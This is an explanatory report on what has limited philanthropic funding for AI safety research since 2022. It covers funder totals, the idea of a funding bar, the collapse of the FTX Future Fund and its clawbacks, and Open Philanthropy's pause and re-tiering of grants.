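# What has limited the money for AI safety research since 2022

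## How AI safety research is paid for and how to tell what limits it

AI safety research is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, especially from systems that pursue unintended goals or that people badly misuse. Some of this work is technical research on the systems themselves, and the rest deals with policy or with training people for the field. AI companies pay for their own safety teams. Outside the companies, most of the money has come from a few wealthy donors, usually through grantmakers, which are organisations or staff members who assess proposals and recommend or make grants, often with someone else's money. Many of the early donors came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per dollar.

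Known spending on AI safety research grew from about $3 million in 2015 to several hundred million dollars in 2025. People in the field have given conflicting reasons why it wasn't higher: donors lost their fortunes, set high standards, lacked staff to read proposals, avoided some kinds of work, or found too few good projects. Each reason calls for a different remedy. For example, extra money doesn't help a proposal that nobody has time to read.

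### Who pays

The largest grantmaker by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly directs the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, for which it directed over $1 billion in total in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for AI safety projects, lists a dozen smaller funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which it keeps up to date. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes mainly the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of part-time evaluators. Longview Philanthropy advises rich donors on where to give. The Long-Term Future Fund for years made smaller grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000.

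AI companies' spending on their own safety teams is harder to see, so outsiders estimate it from headcounts. For 2023, guesses of 5 to 40 safety researchers at each of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture, at $300,000 to $600,000 per person including overheads, give a total of about $32 million a year. A newer rough count, in Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), found 373 people working on safety out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. At the same cost per person, that would be $110 million to $220 million a year, though the count uses no common definition of safety work.

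Little of that money reaches researchers elsewhere. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint fund for outside research with several philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts its size at just over $10 million. OpenAI separately offered another $10 million in grants in December 2023.

Governments also fund AI safety research, sometimes with philanthropists' help. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for it over 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of over £27 million, backed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and private foundations, among others. Many university groups in the field rely largely on grants from the same few donors, so a researcher with an academic post may still depend on Good Ventures.

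### The field before 2022

Open Philanthropy took up AI safety in 2015, when few other donors were interested. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also recall that the young field offered few obvious things to fund. Open Philanthropy therefore backed academic research, new institutions and training, often for people who disagreed about the risks.

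Early funding for AI safety was small. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* lists totals of $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, and forecasts $10.5 million for 2017. By 2019, effective altruist donors were giving about $40 million a year to the field.

Then technology stocks and cryptocurrencies soared, and a belief spread that EA had more money than people able to use it well. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours argued this in July 2021 in *Is effective altruism growing?*, which estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to all EA causes, a sum that had grown by 37 per cent a year since 2015. Donors were giving away only about $420 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of the total. The number of active members, about 7,400, had grown more slowly than the money.

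Todd illustrated the surplus with a deliberately crude calculation. If EA donors employed 30 per cent of a group of 7,500 people at $100,000 each, the wage bill would be $225 million a year. A 2 per cent return on $50 billion would produce $1 billion a year, leaving $775 million unspent. Todd called this a "funding overhang" and concluded that the scarce people were those who could think of ways to spend large sums well, run big projects or evaluate grants. *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022) took a similar view the following May and called for "judicious ambition" in using the new money.

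Todd acknowledged that the estimate was fragile. *The growth of effective altruism*, an October 2021 talk from 80,000 Hours, put the margin of error at a factor of five in either direction. Of the $46 billion, $39 billion belonged to Moskovitz and the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Todd warned that the value of FTX could easily fall by 80 per cent. It fell to nothing in November 2022, and the FTX Future Fund, a new grantmaker that had begun to fund AI safety that year, closed with it. The figures also covered global health and animal welfare, and they compared paper wealth with the number of people working. They did not measure how much of that wealth its owners would release in any one year, or for which projects.

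### Yearly totals, and why they conflict

Public grant records show that annual giving by the main AI safety funds rose by an average of about $13 million a year between 2014 and 2024, reaching about $111 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $13.2 million, the National Science Foundation $10 million, OpenAI's grant programme $9.9 million, and smaller funds the rest. The total excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams and most academic and individual funding.

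The next two years look very different. These are the figures that Manifund had assembled by 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
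| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 |

The columns add up to about $566 million and $1.85 billion, but they count some money twice. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which also makes grants, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives partly through Manifund. Manifund acknowledges the double counting but thinks it makes little difference, which is plausible because Coefficient Giving gives so much more than the others. The overlap matters more when counting independent donors, because Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, also supplied $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and helped pay for the first round of Lightcone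 Commons.

The 2026 column also combines money already granted with amounts that are only hoped for. The bulletin's August forecast for Longview was $350 million, calculated by doubling a half-year total. Its November figure was $200 million, a target taken from Longview's recruitment material. Promised money can also far exceed payments. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million.

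Even for a single funder in a single past year the totals disagree. Four figures are in circulation for Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2024:

- $28 million. The *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, from October 2024, took the public grants database, set aside policy grants and sorted the others mostly by their names. The year had more than two months to run.
- About $50 million. This is what Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported for technical research projects over the full year. Alexander Berger is the organisation's chief executive and could see grants that the public database did not yet show.
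- $63.6 million. The AI safety grants in the public database come to this for the whole year, on a broader definition than technical projects alone.
- $168 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, uses this figure for technical safety, security and field-building together. Field-building means training, fellowships, events and other work that brings people into a field.

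These figures can all be right because they count different things, but mixing them gives a false picture of growth. Coefficient Giving's comparable figure for 2025 is $351 million, so its giving in those fields roughly doubled. Comparing that $351 million with Berger's $50 million would make the growth look sevenfold.

Public records are also late and incomplete. The public database generally leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving recommends to donors other than Good Ventures, and a $160 million grant that it announced in July 2026 was still missing in November. Multi-year grants usually count in full in the year they are signed. The largest discrepancy is in the total for the whole field. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about twenty times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security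 in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, at least four times the $111 million that public records support. Policy work and unpublished gifts probably explain much of the difference.

### The funding bar and the two kinds of capacity

Todd soon regretted the word "overhang", which suggests that a field has a correct amount of money and can have too much. In *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, Todd (2022) proposed talking about a "funding bar" instead, which is the lowest expected good per dollar at which a grantmaker will still approve a grant.

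Suppose a donor ranks all available projects by expected good per dollar and funds them in that order until the budget runs out. The bar is the value per dollar of the last project funded. If the budget is $30 million and four projects cost $10 million each and yield 9, 6, 4 and 2 units of good per dollar, the donor funds the first three and the bar is 4. The project worth 2 is the marginal grant, the one that the next $10 million would pay for, and its value is the expected good from each extra dollar. The bar rises to 6 if the budget shrinks to $20 million, or if the budget stays at $30 million and somebody founds a new $10 million project worth 7.

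A rising bar can therefore mean that donors have become poorer or that the field has become better. Todd guessed that the bar for longtermist causes, which include AI safety, fell from perhaps 10 units in 2015 to 2 at the height of the boom and rose to 3 by July 2022. His ranking also covers projects across decades, so a donor who follows it may turn down a good project today to save money for a better one later.

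The calculation assumes that somebody has assessed every project. Grantmaking capacity is how much money a grantmaker's staff can assess and approve in a given time. Absorptive capacity is how much more money a field's people and organisations can use well in a given time. A research group that doubles its budget, for example, still has to find and train staff. In any year, the money used well is limited to roughly the smallest of three amounts: what donors will release, what grantmakers can assess, and what the field can absorb.

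### Five possible limits and the evidence for each

If donors have too little wealth, grantmakers will turn down proposals they judge good because they have no money left. Something close to this happened in July 2026 at grantmaking.ai, a small programme hosted by Manifund. It drew 581 applications, its reviewers endorsed 91, and its $1 million paid for 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed applications got nothing from that round. If the field as a whole were short of wealth, several funders would raise their standards for grants together after markets fell. A large fortune somewhere in the field is poor evidence against such a shortage, because its holder may give out little of it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, received cryptocurrency with a face value of $665 million in 2021, but its grants for 2025 came to $7.08 million.

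To an applicant, a funder's high bar for grants feels the same as a lack of money, even though the funder could have paid. It is evidence of a high bar when a funder with money to spare considers proposals and rejects them, or when its spending jumps after it changes its mind, while its wealth and the proposals before it have changed little. Berger named disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants as one reason Open Philanthropy spent too slowly before 2025. That is an example of a high bar limiting spending, and such judgments about past grants can be mistaken.

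When there are too few grantmakers, proposals wait unread, funders close open calls, and money goes unspent while groups that everyone rates highly wait for a decision. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) describes all of these problems at Coefficient Giving, where Luke Muehlhauser leads AI policy grantmaking. He expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and wrote that hiring one fewer usually meant this money stayed unspent for another year. In such a case, more money from donors would not help until grantmakers had more time to read proposals.

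Donors may also be unwilling to pay for certain work, whatever its quality. A sign of this is that one funder declines a project that another, with similar aims and standards, is glad to support. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that Good Ventures passed up some outstanding opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups. It could typically point other donors to grants that it considered two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. That gap should close if every donor were willing to fund everything. Some recipients are unwilling too. Todd (2024), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, noted that many think tanks outside the United States did not want to seem under the influence of an American funder. The law also bars foundations from contributing to political campaigns.

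The remaining possibility is that the field has too few good projects or people. If so, we would expect funders to read every application, still fail to spend their budgets, and look for founders themselves. Coefficient Giving's appeal *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* attributes the gaps in the field mainly to a lack of promising applications for most of the activities that funders want. An earlier call, the *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* of 2025, offered about $40 million, and substantially more if the applications were good enough, which suggests that money did not limit that programme. A shortage of this kind can exist even when many people apply. The summer 2023 round of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, had 460 applicants for about 60 places. It may have had plenty of beginners but too few people able to supervise them.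 A shortage of people can also depend on past funding, because today's researchers came through training that somebody paid for years ago.

Several of these explanations can fit the same funding gap. In a reply to Muehlhauser's post, the blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use and asked how that was possible if money was going unspent. He added that SFF hires temporary evaluators who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser answered that a good group might be holding out for a wider mix of donors, or its extra plans might fall below the bar for funding. It might also have become able to use more money since its last grant, with nobody free to check the claim, or it might be waiting its turn. He expected most of the new staff time to go into strategy and the search for founders, which takes far longer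 per dollar than answering applications.

Both sides of that exchange relied on private knowledge of the groups concerned. Funders also have their own interests: Muehlhauser was recruiting grantmakers, and Open Philanthropy's claim about grants two to five times as good appeared in an appeal to donors. Stronger evidence comes from the history of particular proposals: whether anyone read them, why the funder said it rejected them, and whether another donor later paid for them.

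## The FTX Future Fund: a large new donor and its loss in 2022

The FTX Future Fund operated for less than nine months in 2022, giving away money from FTX's founders. It had quickly become one of the largest funders of AI safety research when FTX went bankrupt that November. This is the clearest case of the field losing money because a donor lost a fortune.

### Launch and ways of giving

When it launched in February 2022, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle distribute up to $1 billion. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's chief executive, who had gone into finance to give his earnings away. His colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also contributed. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the Oxford philosopher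 William MacAskill. Avital Balwit had joined them by June.

AI safety was one of the Future Fund's roughly ten areas of interest, alongside pandemics, economic growth and effective altruism. The team particularly wanted to fund projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It saw 2022 as a year for testing ways to give away money on that scale, and began with an open call and a regranting programme.

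The open call ran for three weeks, and the team aimed to decide on most proposals within 14 days. The fund also set aside more than $100 million for a six-month trial of regranting, in which it chose more than 100 people to recommend grants and gave each a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Staff checked the recommended grants mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved them within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and topped up the budgets of those whose choices it liked.

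### Grants up to the summer

In its first progress report, in June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million:

| Route | All grants | Total | AI grants | Total for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All routes | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

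The fund rounded its figures, so the parts don't add up exactly. AI's share was $20 million, or 15 per cent. Some sources give a higher figure of $32 million, sometimes mistakenly treating it as part of the $132 million. That figure comes from a later count of the fund's grants database, which covers a longer period, up to the start of August.

The largest AI grant made through regranting was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant called Elicit, partly to learn how people can supervise AI systems by checking the steps of their work. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million for alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Up to $490,000 went to a nine-week summer course in machine learning and safety for as many as 100 students. Many awards were much smaller, such as $37,500 for one person's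 research. Some grants outside the AI category also helped the field, including $2 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forums where much AI safety research first appears.

AI safety received a fairly small share of the fund's money, even though the fund had plenty to give. The fund accepted 4 per cent of the more than 1,700 applications to its open call, though the rate was much higher for proposals that closely matched its priorities. The team had hoped that technology entrepreneurs from outside the field would start new projects, but most of the applications it liked came from people already working in its areas or in EA. The fund also received requests for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but few were for projects that could start small and show results first.

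This suggests that in early 2022 the field had too few people ready to start good projects, though the shortness of the call weakens the evidence. One reader of the June report doubted that outsiders with full-time jobs could have formed a fundable plan in three weeks. Another, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, did not hear of the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed.

### Grants, promises and the Anthropic investment

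After the collapse, the press reported much larger figures for FTX's support of AI safety. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 news summary, cited a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of this, $500 million was an investment in the AI company Anthropic. FTX received shares it could later sell, and Anthropic could spend the money on building models as well as on safety. The remaining $30 million or so is close to the $32 million in the count of AI safety grants.

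Grant totals also combine money paid with money only promised. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that the Future Fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. The EA Forum wiki (2022) puts the value of its grants at around $100 million. Neither figure shows how much recipients received. The fund pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a research and statistics website, whose trustees declined the money after checking the donor. Other grants came in instalments. Bankman-Fried's family foundation, a separate body, promised the news organisation ProPublica $5 million and paid the first part in February 2022. After the collapse, the foundation put the payments due in 2023 and 2024 on hold.

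### The collapse and the legal claims

In early November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported on a potential conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of the money. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised to grantees whom they could no longer support. They expected many promised grants to go unpaid, and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

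Grantees who were still waiting for money had to find it elsewhere. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) relayed a Reuters report that some researchers at leading universities had lost promised grants, while others were trying to repay theirs before a court could order them to.

Grantees that had already received money faced a possible clawback, a demand by a bankrupt company's estate for the return of money paid out before the bankruptcy. The estate uses the money it recovers, along with the company's other assets, to repay creditors. In the United States, it can pursue payments the company made with intent to defraud its creditors. A charity may have to return the amount of such a payment even if it has honestly spent the money on its mission. A 1998 law protects some donations by individuals, but not donations by companies or gifts made with fraudulent intent.

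Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thinks that extending this protection to companies and foundations would have been a substantial improvement. A commenter replied that this would not have helped in a case like FTX, because gifts made with fraudulent intent would still have been unprotected. The commenter also thought it unreasonable to shield sums as large as the Future Fund's, and had argued earlier that a charity at least gets some use from such money, whereas the victims get nothing. Habryka agreed that this was a tricky area of the law. Any money that charities kept after FTX failed reduced the amount available to repay people who had lost their deposits.

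### What happened to three grantees

FTX's collapse did little damage to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research. ARC had received a $1.25 million grant earlier in 2022, and most of it was unspent. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC concluded that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if the law might let ARC keep it. It set aside the full amount, and other supporters were happy to replace it. By 2024 ARC had returned the grant to the estate, less legal and administrative costs. The field still lost the $1.25 million, because those supporters could have paid for other research.

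Lightcone was in a much worse position. It had received around $4 million in FTX grants during 2022, and by November had spent or committed almost all of it, mainly on shared offices and its forums. The estate claimed about $5 million, including a property deposit still held by an escrow company. On the advice of several lawyers, Habryka left some of the estate's messages unanswered, which he later thought was a mistake. By early 2023 Lightcone had run out of money. It asked Open Philanthropy for help with a settlement but got none, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts. The estate rejected an offer of roughly $700,000 and sued.

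Lightcone Infrastructure eventually returned about half of what FTX had given it and spent another 15 per cent on legal fees, according to its late 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, helped to provide $1.7 million for the settlement. Part of this was an advance on future donations, so Tallinn would pay only half of what the fund's evaluators recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million.

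Lightcone's spending fell from about $8 million a year to $3 million, partly because FTX collapsed and partly because Good Ventures stopped supporting Lightcone. The cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave $1 million in 2023, which helped keep it going.

The largest settlement involved Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other EA projects. In late 2023, Effective Ventures announced that it had paid the estate $26,786,503, everything the two charities had received from FTX in 2022. Habryka reported from a court filing that the American charity's part was $22.5 million. Most of that money had been for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, with about $750,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund. Effective Ventures paid with FTX money it still held and with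 donations from other donors who had agreed to this use, so it could promise new donors that their gifts would not go to FTX's creditors. It also decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, which it expected to take one to two years.

Full repayment was not unusual. Stanford University also agreed to return its gifts from FTX, which totaled about $5.5 million and were largely for pandemic research (Fortune, 2023). Lightcone kept about half of its FTX money, but doing so involved a lawsuit, large legal bills and much of its director's time in 2023.

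### The Anthropic shares

FTX's most valuable asset connected to AI safety was its stake in Anthropic, which its bankruptcy estate sold to repay creditors. The first sale, in March 2024, raised more than $880 million, according to Fortune (2025). In total, the estate received about $1.3 billion for shares that had cost FTX $500 million. The money helped repay customers, who received the dollar value of their holdings as of 11 November 2022, so a customer who had held one bitcoin was owed about $17,000, although bitcoin had reached $96,000 by February 2025.

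The shares were later worth far more. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied FTX's 7.84 per cent stake by a possible company value of $1.5 trillion. That overstates what FTX would have owned, because Anthropic has since issued new shares, reducing earlier investors' percentages. The buyers, including Jane Street, stood to share a $35 billion windfall when Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to Grigera Naón's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (2026).

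This windfall should not count as money lost to AI safety research. The shares belonged to FTX, which had invested money it owed to its customers, and nobody had promised the proceeds to researchers. A solvent FTX might also have sold the shares long before 2026 or spent the gains on other causes.

### How much money the field lost

AI safety likely lost roughly $35 million to $75 million a year in funding, assuming the fund would have continued in the same way. The fund awarded about $32 million for AI safety in its first five months, a rate of about $75 million a year. That rate is probably too high, because the total included the results of an open call that the fund had no immediate plans to repeat. The lower figure counts only regranting, which produced $11 million for AI in a little under four months, or about $35 million a year.

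The missing money was large for the field at the time, equal to between half and all of the combined 2023 AI safety giving of Open Philanthropy (about $46 million) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (about $30 million). Longtermist causes as a whole, which include pandemics as well as AI, depended on FTX even more. A tally of FTX and Open Philanthropy grants in these areas for the first eight months of 2022 came to $139.5 million, with $97 million from FTX. Open Philanthropy's true share was probably larger, since its grants often appear in its public database months after approval.

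The settlements added to the loss because other donors' money went to FTX's creditors, but the added loss to AI safety research was small. ARC's grant and Lightcone's settlement came to a few million dollars, and most of Effective Ventures' much larger payment related to funding for general EA work.

Expected funding fell by much more than actual spending. The fund had talked of giving between $100 million and $1 billion a year. If AI safety had kept its 15 per cent share, it would have received between $15 million and $150 million a year. The top of that range is more than all the main funds together gave to AI safety in 2024. Bankman-Fried had also promised to give away his entire fortune, once estimated at more than $22 billion, and 15 per cent of that would have been over $3 billion for AI safety in the long run.

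People made plans based on such hopes. Lightcone bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into a conference campus called Lighthaven. FTX did not pay for any of this directly, but it had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. Other donors also had to revise their plans. Open Philanthropy temporarily paused most new longtermist commitments, then raised its bar for grants.

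The expected billions were always at risk. Todd had warned in 2021 that FTX's value could crash, and even a solvent FTX would have left the field's funding dependent on cryptocurrency prices. The fraud made the position worse than his warning implied, because part of the fortune was customers' deposits. Recipients could spend the grants that the fund did pay, but some of that money had come from FTX's customers without their knowledge.

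### Did the fund give too freely?

A commenter on the fund's launch announcement worried that a small team judging many short proposals in a hurry would favour well-known people and institutions. The fund also did not publish the names of the regrantors in its regranting programme, which made favouritism harder for outsiders to detect. Supporters of this policy argued that a public list would expose regrantors to flattery and to applications tailored to their tastes.

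After the collapse, Kahn pointed to large grants to groups with close ties to the fund's own team. The Centre for Effective Altruism received $13.9 million, and Longview, whose advisers included MacAskill and Beckstead, received $15 million. In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Pollock complained more broadly that donors had supported Lightcone too freely. Pollock considered more than $7 million a year, apparently with few conditions, a lot for a nonprofit in a young field, and cited the hotel as an example of how Lightcone spent its money. Much of this money came from donors other than FTX, so the criticism also applies to the wider funding boom.

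Judging by the fund's figures, the fast, small grants were probably a minor risk. The 119 grants below $50,000 totalled $2 million, while the 41 grants of $500,000 or more totalled $109 million, or 83 per cent of the money. Staff chose 16 of those large grants themselves, worth $71 million. If the fund was careless, its expensive mistakes were more likely to be among these 16 than among the small stipends from regrantors. The open call does not seem lax either, since the fund turned down 96 per cent of applicants.

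Regranting had advantages for a field with few grantmakers. The team reported that it would not have known about most of the projects regrantors found. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar granted as the open call. With this outside help, a handful of staff approved $132 million in under four months. By comparison, Muehlhauser later expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in their first year. Quick decisions could also change careers. When a regrantor found a law student with a competing job offer, the fund approved a grant within 24 hours, in time for the student to choose biosecurity work instead.

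Fast giving can also fund risky projects that slower funders avoid. Habryka guesses that nobody would have backed the Lighthaven venue without the willingness to take risks that FTX brought to the field, but he thinks the project has been worth its cost. Lighthaven earned about $1.8 million in 2024 against $2.6 million in running costs and interest, and Lightcone expected it to break even in 2025. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from Habryka, who built the venue and was raising money for it.

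Spending grants quickly made the collapse more damaging. ARC could return its grant because most of the money was still in the bank, while Lightcone had spent its grants as quickly as FTX wanted. Slower payments would have left Lightcone with less to repay, but also with more unfunded work when FTX failed.

The most serious failure was in checking where the money came from. Better assessment of research proposals would not have revealed the fraud at FTX. Effective Ventures commissioned an investigation, which found no evidence that anyone at the organization had known of the fraud. Some institutions had looked closely at the donor, however. Our World in Data's trustees refused the grant, and administrators at the University of California, Irvine, reported in 2022 that they could not confirm that the FTX Foundation was a registered charity.

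Whether the grants were good value remains uncertain. In June 2022 the fund estimated that it would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the regrants, by value, itself. This figure measured agreement between staff and regrantors, before most of the projects had produced anything. The team planned a systematic review of the regranting trial for October, and FTX failed in November.

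## Open Philanthropy from 2022 to early 2025: a higher bar and too few grantmakers

After FTX failed, AI safety research outside the AI companies depended mainly on Open Philanthropy. Berger (2023) reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets had lost almost half their value over 2022. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) attributed much of the fall to the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, in which Moskovitz still had a large holding. By then the assets had regained about half of the loss and were about 25 per cent below their level at the end of 2021.

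The fall in its assets interrupted Open Philanthropy's rapid expansion. It had aimed to double its grants across all causes in 2022 and to triple them by 2025. Its grants rose from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, but it dropped its targets for 2024 and 2025. About 30 per cent of everything it had given through 2022 went to longtermist causes, a category it renamed "global catastrophic risks" in 2023. According to Berger, the main limit on longtermist spending had historically been the number and size of good opportunities. These fields became able to use much more money in the same year that Open Philanthropy lost almost half of its assets.

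### The pause of November 2022

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy jointly with Berger, responded to FTX's troubles on 10 November 2022, the day the Future Fund's team resigned. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (Karnofsky 2022), he announced a pause on most new commitments to AI safety, pandemic preparedness and the growth of the EA community. If FTX stopped paying its grantees, Open Philanthropy would have less capital and more proposals, so it would have to approve a smaller share of them.

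Karnofsky had no formula for the bar. Staff worked from general guidance about which requests to fund generously, consider carefully or reject. He expected to need about a month to rethink that guidance. In the meantime, Open Philanthropy would honour its existing commitments and still make some urgent grants, especially small ones. Its open calls would keep accepting applications, but staff would not assess most of them until the pause ended.

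Some readers thought this was the wrong time to hold back. One of them, Jakob, replied to Karnofsky that Open Philanthropy had long complained of a lack of good projects that were ready to start, and that there were now plenty, already staffed and approved by grantmakers it trusted. Jakob added that rescuing them would reassure people who were thinking of founding projects later. James Ozden answered that the Future Fund had approved these projects when money was plentiful, so many might fall below a sensible new bar. He thought some might never find another funder, and he preferred three-month exit grants to give their staff time to find other work.

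Another commenter, Denkenberger, questioned whether the bar needed to rise at all, arguing that EA could justify spending at the 2022 rate even without FTX if it was going to attract more billionaires. Jakob generalized the argument, saying that a donor who expects its bar to fall later should lower it now.

Suppose a donor's bar is 4 units of good per dollar this year, and the donor expects it to fall to 2 next year because new donors will arrive. Moving $1 million from next year's budget to this year's would replace a project worth 2 units per dollar with one worth just under 4. The donor keeps gaining from such transfers until the two bars are equal. Leaving investment returns aside, today's bar should therefore match the donor's best forecast of its future bar, and only unexpected news should change it. FTX's collapse was unexpected, so Jakob agreed that the bar should rise somewhat.

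The underlying disagreement was about how soon other donors would appear. Much more money arrived in 2025 and 2026, which favours Denkenberger's view. But the number of projects worth funding was also growing, and the bar falls only if money grows faster. In November 2022, nobody had good evidence about how fast either would grow.

### How Open Philanthropy set its new bar

The pause lasted until about the end of December. Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, explained how he and his colleagues chose a new bar. Team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky merged their lists and added some grants that FTX's funders had made. One grant ranked above another if Open Philanthropy would choose it when it could make only one of the two. The rankers sometimes split a large grant, because the first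 $1 million might do far more good than the second. Karnofsky then divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1.

To decide how far down the list to go, the team calculated the yearly spending that would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years. If investments return 5 per cent a year after inflation, a donor who spends about 8 per cent of the initial capital every year runs out after 20 years, and one who spends 5.5 per cent runs out after 50. With an illustrative $4 billion, that means $320 million or $220 million a year, and half as much if the capital halves. The team also had to guess what share of Open Philanthropy's money would go to longtermist work, and assumed 30 to 50 per cent.

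They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and to fund tier 5 under certain conditions, for example if a grant would take little time to investigate. Of the money Open Philanthropy had given in longtermist grants over the previous 18 months, 40 per cent had gone to grants in tier 4 or better, and 70 per cent to grants in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky thought 55 per cent was a reasonable estimate of the share that would meet the new bar, which meant that nearly half of the money had gone to grants Open Philanthropy would no longer make. He did not consider those grants bad, and he expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder.

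One grant that would no longer pass the bar helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford. Open Philanthropy made the grant when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful, and later asked the owner, Effective Ventures, to sell the venue. Berger regretted the damage to EA's reputation, but he did not think the grant was a mistake just because it fell below the new bar. He thought that if a funder's past grants all still look good after its expected funding halves, it was probably spending too cautiously before.

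In theory, Karnofsky would have preferred to estimate how much each grant reduced the risk of catastrophe per dollar, and compare that with the least valuable grant Open Philanthropy would ever make. He had tried this and seen others try, but never trusted the results enough to act on them. The bar therefore depended heavily on how fast Open Philanthropy chose to spend its capital. With the same fortune and the same projects, a donor who expected the most important years for AI safety to come within a decade would have chosen to spend faster, and so set a lower bar.

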